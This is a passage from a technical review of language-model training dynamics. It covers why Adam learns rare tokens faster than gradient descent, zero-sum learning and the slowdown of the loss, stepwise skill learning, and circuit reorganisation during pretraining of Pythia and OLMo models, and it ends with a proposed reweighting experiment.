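The same pattern appeared with random batches of 128 images, although the swings were less regular. Opposing groups also appeared in text. In one pair, the last token before the prediction was a colon in both groups, but the next token was "the" in one group and a new line in the other.

### Rare tokens and the choice of optimiser

A few common words make up much of any text, and many rare words together make up much of the rest. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained the language model GPT2-Small on Wikipedia text. They ranked tokens by frequency and divided them into groups that each covered about 10% of the data. The model made progress on every group when trained with Adam, but little or no progress on the rarest groups when trained with ordinary gradient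 descent on random batches.

To test whether frequency was the cause, they modified a dataset of handwritten digits on which gradient descent and Adam both normally reach a loss of zero. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 classes with five images each, so that common and rare classes each made up half of the data. The new images were copies of existing ones with a barcode in one corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam improved on both halves.

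Each step in this experiment used the whole dataset, so the gaps between appearances of a rare class cannot explain the result. Kunstner and colleagues explain it with a simple model in which each class has its own weight. If class k makes up a share π_k of the data and the learning rate is η, gradient descent multiplies the error on that class by (1 − η·π_k) at each step. If η is large enough to remove all the error on the most common class in one step, a class 1,000 times rarer loses only 0.1% of its error per step and needs about 693 steps to halve it. Raising η further would eventually make training unstable on the common class.

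Because Adam rescales gradients by their recent size, a class that produces small gradients can still cause steps of normal size. Kunstner and colleagues got similar results with an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient, and found that giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped gradient descent. They do not claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage, and they note that gradient descent can learn rare classes quickly if different examples barely overlap.

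With random batches, Adam only partly removes the effect of frequency. If only one pattern affects a certain weight, and it appears in a fraction q of batches, the running average of the gradient is proportional to q. Adam divides this by an estimate of the gradient's size, which is proportional to √q, so the weight moves at about √q of its full speed. In batches of 256, this is about 48% for a pattern in 0.1% of examples and 16% for one in 0.01%. Making the pattern ten times rarer therefore slows Adam by a factor of only about three, compared with ten for gradient descent.

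This complicates any account based on the size of the minority's gradient. Chou and Hoang's optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients in the same way. Multiplying the minority's gradient by a factor w, as in the experiment proposed earlier, would have little effect on weights that only the minority affects, because Adam would soon cancel the factor. It would still change the balance between the two groups in weights that both affect. Anyone running the experiment should therefore measure weight changes as well as gradients.

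Kunstner and colleagues also measure training loss on rare labels, not on exceptions to a shortcut. Memorising the rare tokens would therefore count as progress.

### Opposed gradients and the slowing of the loss

Language models improve quickly at first and then much more slowly. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, studied this slowdown in models with 14 million to 472 million weights and in two larger models from the OLMo family. When both the loss and the number of steps are on logarithmic scales, the loss curve looks like two straight lines that meet at a bend. After the bend, the loss at step T is approximately

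(loss at the bend) × (step of the bend / T)^s,

where s is the slope of the second line. The last column of the table gives the fall in loss that this formula implies each time the number of steps doubles.

| Model | Step of the bend | Loss at the bend | s | Fall in loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.013 | 0.9% |
| 144M | 6,000 | 3.25 | 0.023 | 1.6% |
| 472M | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.4% |
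| OLMo-1B | 3,700 | 2.86 | 0.034 | 2.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.053 | 3.6% |

Mircea and colleagues attribute the bend to what they call zero-sum learning, in which improving the prediction of some tokens makes others worse. They measure it by

D = 1 − |sum of the changes in loss| / (sum of the sizes of those changes).

D is 0 if every token improves and 1 if the gains and losses cancel exactly. If half the tokens improve by 1.0 and the other half get worse by 0.9, D is about 0.95. The change in average loss equals the average size of the changes multiplied by 1 − D.

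During the slowdown, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which alone makes progress ten times slower. The average size of the changes fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which accounts for a factor of only 1.5. Gradients on different tokens also became more opposed, although they were already strongly opposed at the start of training. The loss surface became flatter during this period, so the growing sensitivity that Rosenfeld and Risteski describe does not explain the slowdown.

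This is good evidence that conflicts between examples accompany slow progress in real language models, but weaker evidence that the conflicts cause the slowdown. The formula for D divides the slowdown into two parts but does not explain why the gains and losses began to cancel. Gradients must cancel wherever training stalls, whatever the reason, as they did in the parity networks that kept using the shortcut.

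Mircea and colleagues also did not sort tokens by whether a shortcut predicts them correctly. They treat the opposition as an obstacle to learning, whereas under the saturation hypothesis the minority's opposing gradient eventually leads to a better rule. Larger models made faster progress after the bend, and more of their weights had gradients that agreed across tokens. These results are compatible with Chou and Hoang's view that a network needs spare capacity to resolve a conflict, but Mircea and colleagues did not look for new circuits.

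### Skills learned in order of frequency

A language model could also learn rare patterns late because they are rare. Michaud and colleagues propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful skills first. They assume that the frequency of the k-th most frequent skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), and that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. The number of skills learned after S steps is then proportional to S^(1/(α+1)), and the loss that further training can remove is proportional to S^(−α/(α+1)).

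One synthetic test was built so that a smooth fall in average loss could come from sudden drops on individual tasks. Each input specified one of 500 tasks, and each task was to compute the parity of a different set of three bits out of 100. Task frequencies followed a power law with exponent α + 1. With α = 0.4, the hundredth most common task was about 630 times rarer than the most common. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, but the average over all tasks fell smoothly. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order from most to least common.

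No shortcut fails in this test, and the network can learn one task without abandoning its solution to another. It can therefore improve late on rare examples by adding a skill, without replacing circuits on a large scale.

The evidence from real language models is less clear. The loss on a few tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but most tokens improved over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the tokens that improved gradually depend on several skills, but acknowledge that learning may not consist of discrete steps. To estimate how common different skills are, they also grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients in the smallest Pythia model. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24 against rank, while the predicted slope was −1.08. The method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so this is only a rough match.

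The assumed link between frequency and learning time also depends on the optimiser. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under ordinary gradient descent, which agrees with the results of Kunstner and colleagues. Factors other than frequency may also affect the order in which skills are learned. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews other explanations, including that some skills are prerequisites for others.

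*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights and up to 300 billion training tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed flat, dropped over a short interval and then levelled off. The same token's loss dropped at a similar time across random seeds, which suggests that the data largely determine the timing. The loss dropped early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, and this distribution of learning times accounted for most of the shape of the average loss curve.

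They then used an earlier run to find passages with many tokens that the model learns between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and sampled those passages more often from step 2,000 onwards in a new run. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original data.

This is one of the few experiments at this scale that changes the weight of selected examples after training has begun. It shows that the choice of examples matters at a given stage, but the selected passages are those the model is about to learn, not necessarily those with the largest errors. Giving extra weight to the largest errors could have a quite different result, because a token the model never learns can have a large loss throughout training. Wang and colleagues also did not test whether the extra passages changed which circuits the model used.

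### Circuits and features during pretraining

The clearest evidence of internal change comes from the study of subject-verb agreement described in the first section, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. It covers one Pythia model with a billion weights and ten smaller ones that differ only in their random seed. The models learned agreement by about step 2,000 of 143,000, but none had the same three leading attention heads then as at the end. In the larger model, the head that later carried most of the information had become the most important by step 18,000.

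The number of neurons needed at the subject did not fall steadily. In the larger model, it was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller models, it rose sharply when the loss spiked. Some changes in a circuit may therefore come from unstable training steps rather than from rare examples.

The researchers leave open what caused the reorganisation and do not identify rare data as the cause. They suggest that an early, diffuse circuit may serve as a scaffold for a more specialised one.

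Their accuracy figures offer some evidence against a role for minority errors. A natural shortcut is to make the verb agree with the nearest noun, which fails in "The keys to the cabinet are". In the larger model, accuracy on test sentences of this form fell from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end, and the remaining errors were in sentences where the nearer noun differed in number from the subject. If errors on such sentences had driven the reorganisation, performance on them should have improved. However, the decline is only about 8 of 192 sentence pairs, and the reorganisation might have had other benefits.

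*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a behaviour for which accuracy falls below chance early in training and then recovers. As in the parity networks, the below-chance accuracy suggests that the model relies on a rule that gives the wrong answer. The study takes an attention head that matters in the trained model and measures it at earlier checkpoints. In a model with 160 million weights, the head gave 0.9% of its attention to the relevant repeated item at step 2,000, when performance was lowest, and 85% by step 3,000, as performance recovered. The timing links the head to the recovery, but these measurements do not show which training examples led the model to use it.

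Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, also appear abruptly. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) describes earlier work that found a bump in the loss curve at the same time as a sudden improvement in in-context learning. Repeated text can make copying useful without any set of exceptions, so this sharp change is not evidence of a minority group either. In-context learning can also fade later, even when it gives the right answers.

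The training data may change late in pretraining. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, including two from a final stage in which the learning rate falls and the model trains on about 51 billion tokens of selected text, compared with about 4 trillion tokens in the main stage. Accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition, from 27% to 60% on easy science questions and from 38% to 98% on a multiple-choice task about colours. The researchers think the new data mixture is the likely cause, because such mixtures contain more text related to these tasks. The learning rate changed at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

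The same study adds to the doubts about circuit searches raised in the first section. On the colour task, removing a circuit that contained up to 30% of the model's components reduced accuracy to 28–30%, while removing random parts of the same size reduced it to 38–63%. When the circuit was limited to 10% of the components, removing random parts reduced accuracy just as much as removing the circuit.

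*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) makes the most direct claim of grokking at scale. It studies a model with 7 billion weights that sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The researchers report that generalisation emerged well after memorisation, and that different examples took more similar routes through the experts as generalisation emerged. Changes in routing can reveal a reorganisation without a separate test set, but they do not identify its cause. Unlike in the original grokking experiments, the overall training loss stays well above zero.

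Crosscoders, used in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), could also help date such changes. They describe the internal values of several checkpoints with one shared set of features. If a feature is weak in an early checkpoint and strong in a late one, the model probably acquired or strengthened it in between. To find out why, researchers would still have to change the training data or the gradients.

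### What has been observed at scale

The table compares the steps in the small-model accounts with the evidence from larger models and natural data.

| Step | Evidence from larger models and natural data |
|---|---|
| Frequent patterns come before rare ones | Observed, but the delay depends on the optimiser |
| Some tokens saturate while others keep large errors | Observed in Pythia, but some of the errors are unavoidable |
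| Gradients on different examples oppose each other | Observed in image networks and language models |
| Circuits change after performance has levelled off | Observed for subject-verb agreement |
| Minority gradients cause a change of circuit | Not directly tested in language-model pretraining |
| Weight decay determines when a circuit changes | Not directly tested in language-model pretraining |
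| The old shortcut survives beside the core rule | Supported in image networks, but not tested for a known shortcut during language-model pretraining |
| Skewed data helps a model find a rule | Supported for factual recall in invented biographies, but not tested on natural text with a shortcut |

Subject-verb agreement would be a practical case for the reweighting experiment proposed for the parity networks. Researchers could train copies of the billion-parameter Pythia model from step 2,000, varying only the weight of the loss on verbs whose subject and nearest noun differ in number, and record when the later attention head takes over.

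Training each copy to step 18,000 would take about 34 billion tokens, roughly a ninth of the full run. The researchers would need to identify the relevant verbs automatically and check that the reweighting changed the updates, since Adam can cancel part of it. If the later head still took over at the same time when these verbs had almost no weight, the verbs' gradients could not be the main cause of the reorganisation.
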